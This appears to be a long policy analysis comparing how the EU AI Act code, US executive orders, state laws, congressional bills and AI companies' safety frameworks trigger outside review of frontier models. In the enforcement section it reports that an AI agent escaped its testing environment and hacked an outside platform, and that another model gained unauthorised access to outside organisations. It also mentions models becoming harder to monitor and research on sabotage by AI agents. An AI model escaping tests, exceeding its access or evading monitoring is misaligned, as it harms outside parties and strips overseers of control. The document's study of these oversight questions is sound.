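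A model already on the market can also need a new assessment. Grounds include more training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. Hazel can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold. Like the EPA's rules on significant new uses, this provision covers products that have changed since their first review.

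### What outside evaluators receive and decide

For most risks and test methods, the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests. This period is separate from the 20-day public call for evaluators, and the two would take eight weeks if run one after the other.

Evaluators should also receive enough computing power and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few safeguards. They must have expertise in the risk, protect confidential information and not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially. Suitable backgrounds for test teams include a relevant doctorate, experience designing a widely used test, or three years' work in the field.

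The evaluators cannot block a release. The developer judges by its own criteria whether the risks are acceptable. For the four listed risks, these criteria must include measurable capability levels that serve as danger thresholds. The developer also includes any available evaluators' reports in its own report and explains whether and how they influenced its decision. Under the code, a model's novelty therefore determines who tests it, but whether the developer may release it depends on how dangerous it is.

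### Biometric systems and missing standards

The AI Act contains another novelty trigger, which compares products with written standards, as the FAA does with aircraft. It covers high-risk biometric systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd, sort people by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Under Article 43(1), a company can assess such a system itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. If the standards do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor accredited for the task. Where standards are missing, the Commission can issue its own specifications, which have much the same effect.

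A notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documents, then grants or refuses a certificate. Evaluators under the code do not have that power.

Suppose two companies sell face-recognition software. The first follows every standard and assesses itself. The second replaces the standard test for racial bias with a better one of its own, so a notified body must assess its software, even though that software may be fairer. If there were no standards, both companies would need a notified body's assessment, however ordinary their software.

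This trigger does not cover most other high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 43(2) lets their makers do the assessment themselves, whether or not standards exist. According to the Act's recitals, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety, where the risks are different. The Commission can extend outside assessment later, taking into account whether notified bodies have enough capacity. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the rules for that product, which often require assessment by a notified body.

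The biometric rule does not apply yet, largely because the standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. A finished standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

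The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the high-risk rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. If neither standards nor substitute specifications are in place by December 2027, all new biometric systems in the high-risk category will need to be assessed by a notified body.

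The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. Their developers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists.

### Objections from industry

Technology companies objected during drafting that the code went further than the law. In March 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. The objection has some basis in the text. Article 55 requires developers to test their models but does not specify who should do it, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Act can therefore be read as leaving the choice to developers, whereas the code calls for outside testing unless they justify leaving it out.

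Industry accepted some role for outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that it can help confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise, but only "in appropriate contexts". The disagreement was mainly over who decides when outside testing is appropriate.

In the chapter's recitals, the drafters justify exempting similar models on the grounds that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid. They cite the precautionary principle as the reason to test unfamiliar models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) bases the involvement of outsiders on the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and treats qualified, independent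 evaluators as crucial to reliable results. That is a reasonable reading of a broadly worded duty, though a developer could still argue that its own tests fulfil it.

Most of the best-known Western developers accepted the code anyway. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is not on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that Meta is also absent. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 but can propose other ways to do so. Signing does not guarantee compliance, since the chapter does not treat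 adherence to the code as conclusive evidence of it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office's power to evaluate models is a check on developers who claim an exemption too readily. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can use this power when the information it requested is insufficient, or when the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In Hazel's case, officials could run the cyber benchmarks on Medium themselves.

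So far the office has mostly requested information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August and adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

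Two security incidents in the summer of 2026 made the questions more urgent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

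The incidents also exposed uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This matters for outside evaluation because the code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but only lighter tests, without outside evaluators, at intermediate points in development. A model could therefore cause harm in the developer's laboratory before any outsider was due to examine it.

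*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman warning in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering facts two months later. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

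The public reports of these requests do not mention any dispute over whether a model resembled its reference model, so nobody outside the European Commission and the companies can tell how strictly officials interpret the three tests. Officials have made more visible progress on defining who counts as a qualified evaluator. At a workshop in July 2026, the Commission presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. A clear system would make it harder for a developer to claim that it had found no suitable evaluator.

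The AI Office needs staff to check developers' claims, and its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including figures for training compute and evaluation results. The compute figures are used to place a model above the 10^25 threshold, and the evaluation results are used to show that it scores no higher than its reference model.

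## What triggers outside review in the United States

The European code compares a new model with one that reviewers have already assessed, but no published American rule does. Outside review in the United States, much of it voluntary, starts when a model is good enough at hacking, when a developer is large enough, or on a set date. The closest thing to a novelty trigger is a clause in a bill that Congress has not passed, and it would apply only to the largest developers.

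### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which created the category of covered frontier models in June 2026, addresses only the dangers of advanced cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, determines which models qualify after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other officials.

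Participation is voluntary. A participating developer can ask officials during development whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. Officials and the developer then choose those partners together. A partner might be an electricity company that uses the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers get a similar model.

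Under the order's text, a model's novelty does not affect whether it is covered. Birch's model found a record 70 of 100 planted software flaws. If the secret threshold corresponds to 60 flaws, the order covers Birch's model and every later model that finds more than 60, including those that set no record. If the threshold corresponds to 80, the order does not cover Birch's model, despite its record.

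The order rules out mandatory licensing, so officials cannot use it to block a release, but the government can pressure developers in other ways. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the president can still demand information from companies about capabilities that matter to national security, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act. A covered frontier model would also be a strong candidate for export controls, so a developer that volunteers a model may help justify restricting it.

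Developers also have little way of knowing in advance whether a model will be designated. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities or set a deadline for officials to answer, and it lets officials share results only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini concludes that a developer would have limited ability to challenge a designation. Under the European code, by contrast, a developer can read the three similarity tests and estimate how its model will do.

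The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

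If the test questions were published, developers could train their models on them and adversaries could learn what the government worries about. The proposal would keep the questions secret and still add a second opinion. But the research centres work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI industry than of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking.

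### The unpublished framework

The order left the details of the voluntary arrangement to a framework that officials would design with developers. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this did not say what the framework contained.

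On 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had urged President Trump to release it. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had also sought the documents through a freedom of information request and a lawsuit.

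The government responded to Protect Democracy with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The pages did little more than identify two of the White House technology officials involved. In October, the Federation of American Scientists still described the assessment of models and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes, with no public criteria for either.

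Because the framework is secret, people who haven't read it cannot rule out that novelty triggers review. Officials might, for example, have agreed with companies to examine any model that clearly surpasses its predecessors, whatever its score on the cyber benchmark, though the order gives no reason to think they did.

### State laws

Three states have laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and impose the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

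New York's law resembles California's partly because the governor negotiated amendments after the legislature had passed a bill that differed more, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows both.

The central duty is to publish a frontier AI framework. KPMG describes this as a set of technical and organisational protocols that a large developer must document and put into practice. The framework includes the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability potentially catastrophic. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the deadline for incident reports as 15 days in California, whose law has applied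 since January 2026, and 72 hours in New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027.

In California and New York, a model's capabilities do not oblige its developer to bring in outside reviewers. A large developer must explain how it uses third parties and disclose in its report on each new model how far they were involved. The report is due because the model is new to the market, even if it does exactly what competitors' models did a year earlier, so the reporting requirement is not a novelty trigger in the sense used here.

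*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies some power to check their claims. This information is supposed to help legislators write better rules later. Under a novelty trigger, outsiders would collect the evidence, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on what the developer reports.

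Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that the annual audits begin in 2028.

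Suppose Alder needs an Illinois audit every March because its revenue is large enough and it already has another model above 10^26 operations. It finishes the laboratory model in April and releases it in May. The auditor doesn't see how Alder handled the release until the following March, ten months later. If Alder's framework covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Alder followed it, the auditor could report full compliance even though nobody outside the company had examined the nine days of unattended laboratory work.

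The compute threshold also leaves out many models. Alder 3 is above the European threshold but well below the American one, so the state laws would not treat it as a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the concern that compute thresholds can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The problem grows each year as better training methods let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations.

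### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would create a national system. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill uses the same 10^26 figure as the states but sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside review |
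|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None required, but reports on new models must disclose how far third parties took part |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

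Counting expenditure changes which companies need an audit. A start-up that earned $90 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need one under the bill, but its revenue is far too low to trigger the Illinois requirement.

An auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models that the company used only internally. In the example above, an auditor could pass Alder for following its framework, while a verifier could report that the framework was inadequate because it did not cover unattended laboratories.

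To pass the verifier's review, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test similar to the FDA's weighing of a device's benefits against its risks. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Because the risk must be foreseeable, an unprecedented capability may not count as a catastrophic risk if nobody can yet describe how it could cause such an incident.

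#### The clause closest to a novelty trigger

The bill would also require verifiers to report between regular assessments. A verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report after determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of new information, "emergent model capabilities" or material changes to a model. The same applies if the corrective actions it recommended are no longer enough, or if something the developer told the government has become inaccurate or misleading.

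Suppose a very large developer trains a model like Alder 3 two months after a favourable report. The verifier learns about the laboratory work and concludes that the developer's safeguards are no longer adequate. It has seven days to report this to the developer and the Department of Commerce. The developer then has seven days to send the verifier a plan for responding, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on it. Commerce must receive the plan and the opinion within twenty-one days of the verifier's report. The process can take four weeks, and the developer may keep using the model during that time.

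This clause differs from a novelty trigger mainly in its default. The earlier favourable finding stands until the verifier determines that it is wrong, so a verifier that is only unsure about a new capability has no duty to file a supplemental report. Under a novelty trigger, that uncertainty alone would require further review.

The Under Secretary for AI Security, the Commerce official in charge, could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a serious incident. The Under Secretary could use this power whenever an unfamiliar capability appeared, but would not be required to.

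Neither verifiers nor auditors could block a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, but only because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a model that was only unfamiliar would not qualify. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a final order of 90 days, which the secretary could renew. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

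#### Thresholds, state law and progress in Congress

The bill would allow officials to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. If better methods produced a very capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. The European Commission, by comparison, can designate an individual model below its threshold.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. That would probably displace most of what the three state laws require, including the Illinois audits.

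The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

### Other proposals in Congress

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. As reported, the government's power to block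 a model would depend on danger, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the government would first have to persuade a judge.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to do more of the testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles she released in October, without legislative text. Under these principles, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for frontier models. Government and third-party testers would then test models continuously, with independent audits to confirm compliance.

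Cantwell's principles call for heightened review of systems with dangerous capabilities and of systems whose capacity for self-improvement might bypass safety controls. Both are danger thresholds, although nobody has much experience assessing the second. Standards could include a novelty trigger like the European one for biometric systems, which requires outside assessment wherever the standards have gaps. Cantwell's plan does not need one for testing, because outside testers would already test every model subject to the standards.

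An earlier federal bill, which Biometric Update covered in October 2025, would base review on training compute. The Department of Energy would run standardised and sometimes classified tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would look for a wide range of problems, including loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, so government testers would at least examine a model with an unfamiliar ability if it was above the compute threshold.

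### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "police yourselves". According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

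The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

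Dates therefore trigger this review too, and the first deadline applies to all six companies regardless of what their models can do. The auditors may arrive a month before the companies have finished the standards they will be audited against. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Since the pledges are voluntary, a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

### What a novelty trigger would add

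The table sets out who reviews what under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What sets off outside review | Who reviews | What the reviewer can do | Role of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability above a secret threshold, if the developer takes part | Federal agencies | Examine the model for up to 30 days | None in the order |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing compulsory | Anyone the developer invites | Whatever the developer allows | None |
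| SB 315 | A year passes, from 2028 | An independent auditor | Check and report on compliance | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | A year passes | An independent auditor | Check and report on compliance | None |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Six months pass at most, or an earlier finding no longer holds | A licensed verifier | Judge safeguards, recommend changes and refer imminent risks | New capabilities can lead to an extra report |
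| White House accord | The deadline of 31 December 2026 | An auditor the company hires | Advise, without legal force | None |

American triggers for outside review depend mainly on size, scheduled dates and one type of danger. Other dangers, such as biological weapons, are addressed mainly in frameworks that developers write themselves. State law requires large developers to publish those frameworks, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to pay someone to check compliance, but the developers still choose the thresholds.

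A novelty trigger would make the biggest difference to a model like Alder 3. At its actual size, and with only modest hacking skills, it falls under none of the American requirements for outside review in the table unless its developer signed the accord. Even then, an auditor might concentrate on the company's controls and never test the model. A novelty trigger without a size threshold would send it to outside assessors, but somebody would then have to compare every small model with the baseline, including thousands that do nothing new. A lower threshold, such as the European figure of 10^25, would be a compromise that covers Alder 3 but not most small developers.

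For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a novelty trigger would mainly change when review happens and what it covers. Assessors would examine the laboratory work before release, instead of an auditor examining Alder's paperwork the following March. An annual audit would still help check whether Alder kept its promises about security or staff access, which a test of one model would not reveal.

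In cybersecurity, the trigger would partly duplicate the executive order. Outside assessors and NSA officials might both spend weeks testing the same model because of its unprecedented hacking ability. Drafters could avoid this by counting a government examination as the heavier review, but only if the officials shared enough of their findings for others to use the model as a reference. The order does not require them to share anything, and a classified result would not much help a private assessor evaluate the next model.

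A separate novelty trigger would overlap most with the FRONTIER Act's rules for very large developers. Their verifiers would already have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to respond to emergent capabilities. The trigger would add little beyond the change of default. Officials might be able to make that change without another act of Congress, because the bill would require them to set minimum requirements for assessments. They could require each report to list the capabilities it covered and to treat any others as unassessed. For example, a verifier that had approved a model for one afternoon of unattended laboratory work could not rely on the same report for nine days of it.

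## The thresholds AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had safety frameworks before American state laws required large developers to publish them. The frameworks mainly use thresholds based on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Whether a capability is new matters less, and mostly affects which risks a company tracks and when it tests again. A company whose model reaches a threshold usually has to add safeguards, but rarely has to bring in outsiders.

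### The harms the companies watch for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons.** The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing novel weapons of this kind requires. A well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists.
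- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** AI can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

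None of the four covers cyberattacks, which matters for the Claude Mythos case below.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a "high" and a "critical" level for each. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. One of the critical levels comes close to describing what Alder 3 can do. A model reaches it if it can operate laboratory equipment through the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. Alder 3 has made only dyes, so it has not shown that ability, but anyone applying the framework to it would have to ask whether its ability to do nine days of unattended chemistry carries over to biology.

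Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. If a test score of 60 corresponded to the critical level, and models typically gained up to 15 points between rounds of testing, an alert threshold of 45 would give the company time to prepare. The alert would still be a danger threshold, with a margin added, because every model that scored 45 would trigger it, even if earlier models had already reached that score. The April version also introduced another type of level, called tracked capability levels, in certain fields.

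Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* starts with catastrophic outcomes, then identifies scenarios that could lead to them and the capabilities each scenario would need. Meta introduced it in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a more rigorous replacement for its earlier framework.

### Where novelty comes in

Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model with a high capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with a critical capability could open "unprecedented" new ones. OpenAI used this distinction to write the thresholds, but it does not check whether each model's routes to harm are new. An OpenAI model that reaches the critical cyber level a year after a rival's model is still critical, even though the route to harm is no longer new.

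OpenAI also uses novelty to decide which risks its framework covers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible to qualify. OpenAI calls a harm "net new" if nobody could cause it at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same skills using existing tools but no frontier AI. The framework gives tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. If the baseline moved with the market, a risk would stop counting as new as soon as somebody released a model that created it.

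Under OpenAI's criteria, a risk that nobody can measure yet stays out of the tracked categories. OpenAI can place it in the research categories, which it studies but does not tie to the same thresholds. Under a novelty trigger, by contrast, the lack of a test would count toward sending Alder 3 to outside reviewers.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, which the company replaced in April 2026, used novelty to narrow its thresholds. It based them on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Suppose a model gives a terrorist group useful advice on spreading a toxin, but the group could get equally good advice from textbooks and models already on the market. The advice is dangerous, but the model does not uniquely enable the attack. Meta's test therefore reduced concern about dangers that already existed, which is different from adding review when a product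 is new.

Anthropic once had a rule much closer to a novelty trigger. Its October 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment for any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the size of a training run with improvements in method. Six months of accumulated improvements after training also required a new assessment. Because each model was compared with the last one fully assessed, small increases could not add up unnoticed. If Anthropic had fully assessed one model and then released two more, each with twice the effective compute of the one before, the second would have reached the fourfold threshold. Medical devices lack this protection when each new device uses the previous one as its predicate.

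The current policy drops that rule but keeps a similar one. When Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new one. Models that it uses only internally need an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that they could pose misalignment or research risks significantly greater than those it has published on. This rule compares new models with a baseline and covers internal use, which many release-based rules miss. However, Anthropic makes the comparison itself, and the resulting analysis is its own rather than an outside assessment.

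In late 2025 Anthropic used a similar comparison because it had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached an earlier danger threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had therefore promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", whether or not the model reached the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to need one. Comparing a new model with Opus 4.5 was easier than deciding whether it could do the work of a junior researcher, and it let Anthropic report without waiting for a finding it might have made too late.

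In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, DeepMind similarly planned extra evaluations for any model that showed signs of an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones.

| Company | Novelty element | What it decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Unprecedented" routes to harm | Where the critical level lies | Part of the 2025 framework, which OpenAI still uses |
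| OpenAI | "Net new" harm | Which risks OpenAI tracks | Same as above |
| Meta | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat | Whether a model reaches a threshold | Belongs to the earlier framework |
| Anthropic | "Notably more capable" than the last assessed model | When to run a full assessment | Dropped |
| Anthropic | "Significantly more capable" than models already analysed in public | When to publish an extra risk analysis | In force |

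Anthropic's policy also has a commitment that applies only while the company is ahead. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model above the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it must delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The reasoning is that a company with a long lead can wait without losing the market, while a company level with its rivals may achieve nothing by waiting except losing the market to them. The second and third companies to build such a model may therefore face weaker constraints than the first.

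### What crossing a threshold requires

Early versions of Anthropic's policy had the strictest consequence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding. At the automated-research threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

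Anthropic's remaining commitments are mostly internal. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including automatic filters, controls on who can bypass them, and rewards for people who find ways around them. At the automated-research threshold, it plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious conduct by staff or by other AI systems.

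Anthropic ties external review to that last threshold. It plans to have at least one disinterested expert body review its risk reports, the general assessments it publishes every three to six months. But it must complete a full external review only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information an outside safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review. Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions, have about 30 days to comment, and publish their views. The chief executive and another senior officer still decide whether to go ahead.

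Reaching a biological-weapons threshold therefore does not by itself require outside review of an Anthropic model. Separately from these rules, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but this happens on a schedule, about once a year, rather than in response to a model's capabilities.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its high level, and also during development if the model reaches its critical level. The framework provides for outside testing when OpenAI decides that a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI says these tests supplement its own. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of offensive hacking, deception, long periods of independent work and the planning of laboratory experiments.

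Google DeepMind promises to prepare safeguards for each critical level and to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". A published analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Under its earlier framework, Meta would hold back a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not make that model safe enough.

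Outside review has gone further in practice than these documents require. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which all four companies took part. The study examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It covered a fixed four-week period and did not depend on any model reaching a threshold.

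### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

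A general release would have given attackers the same ability before anyone could repair the flaws. Anthropic instead gave the model to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts.

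No written threshold required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier and, like the current version, had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic cited the model's large increase in capabilities and said the policy's requirements were not the reason for the decision.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because its capabilities were both new and dangerous. An equally large jump in translation would probably not have led the company to withhold the model. If a rival had already been selling an equally capable model, withholding Mythos would have given defenders much less extra time. A novelty trigger would have required outside review of Mythos without determining who could use it. Anthropic decided that first, and its staff could do so quickly because they did not have to show that the model met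 a written definition.

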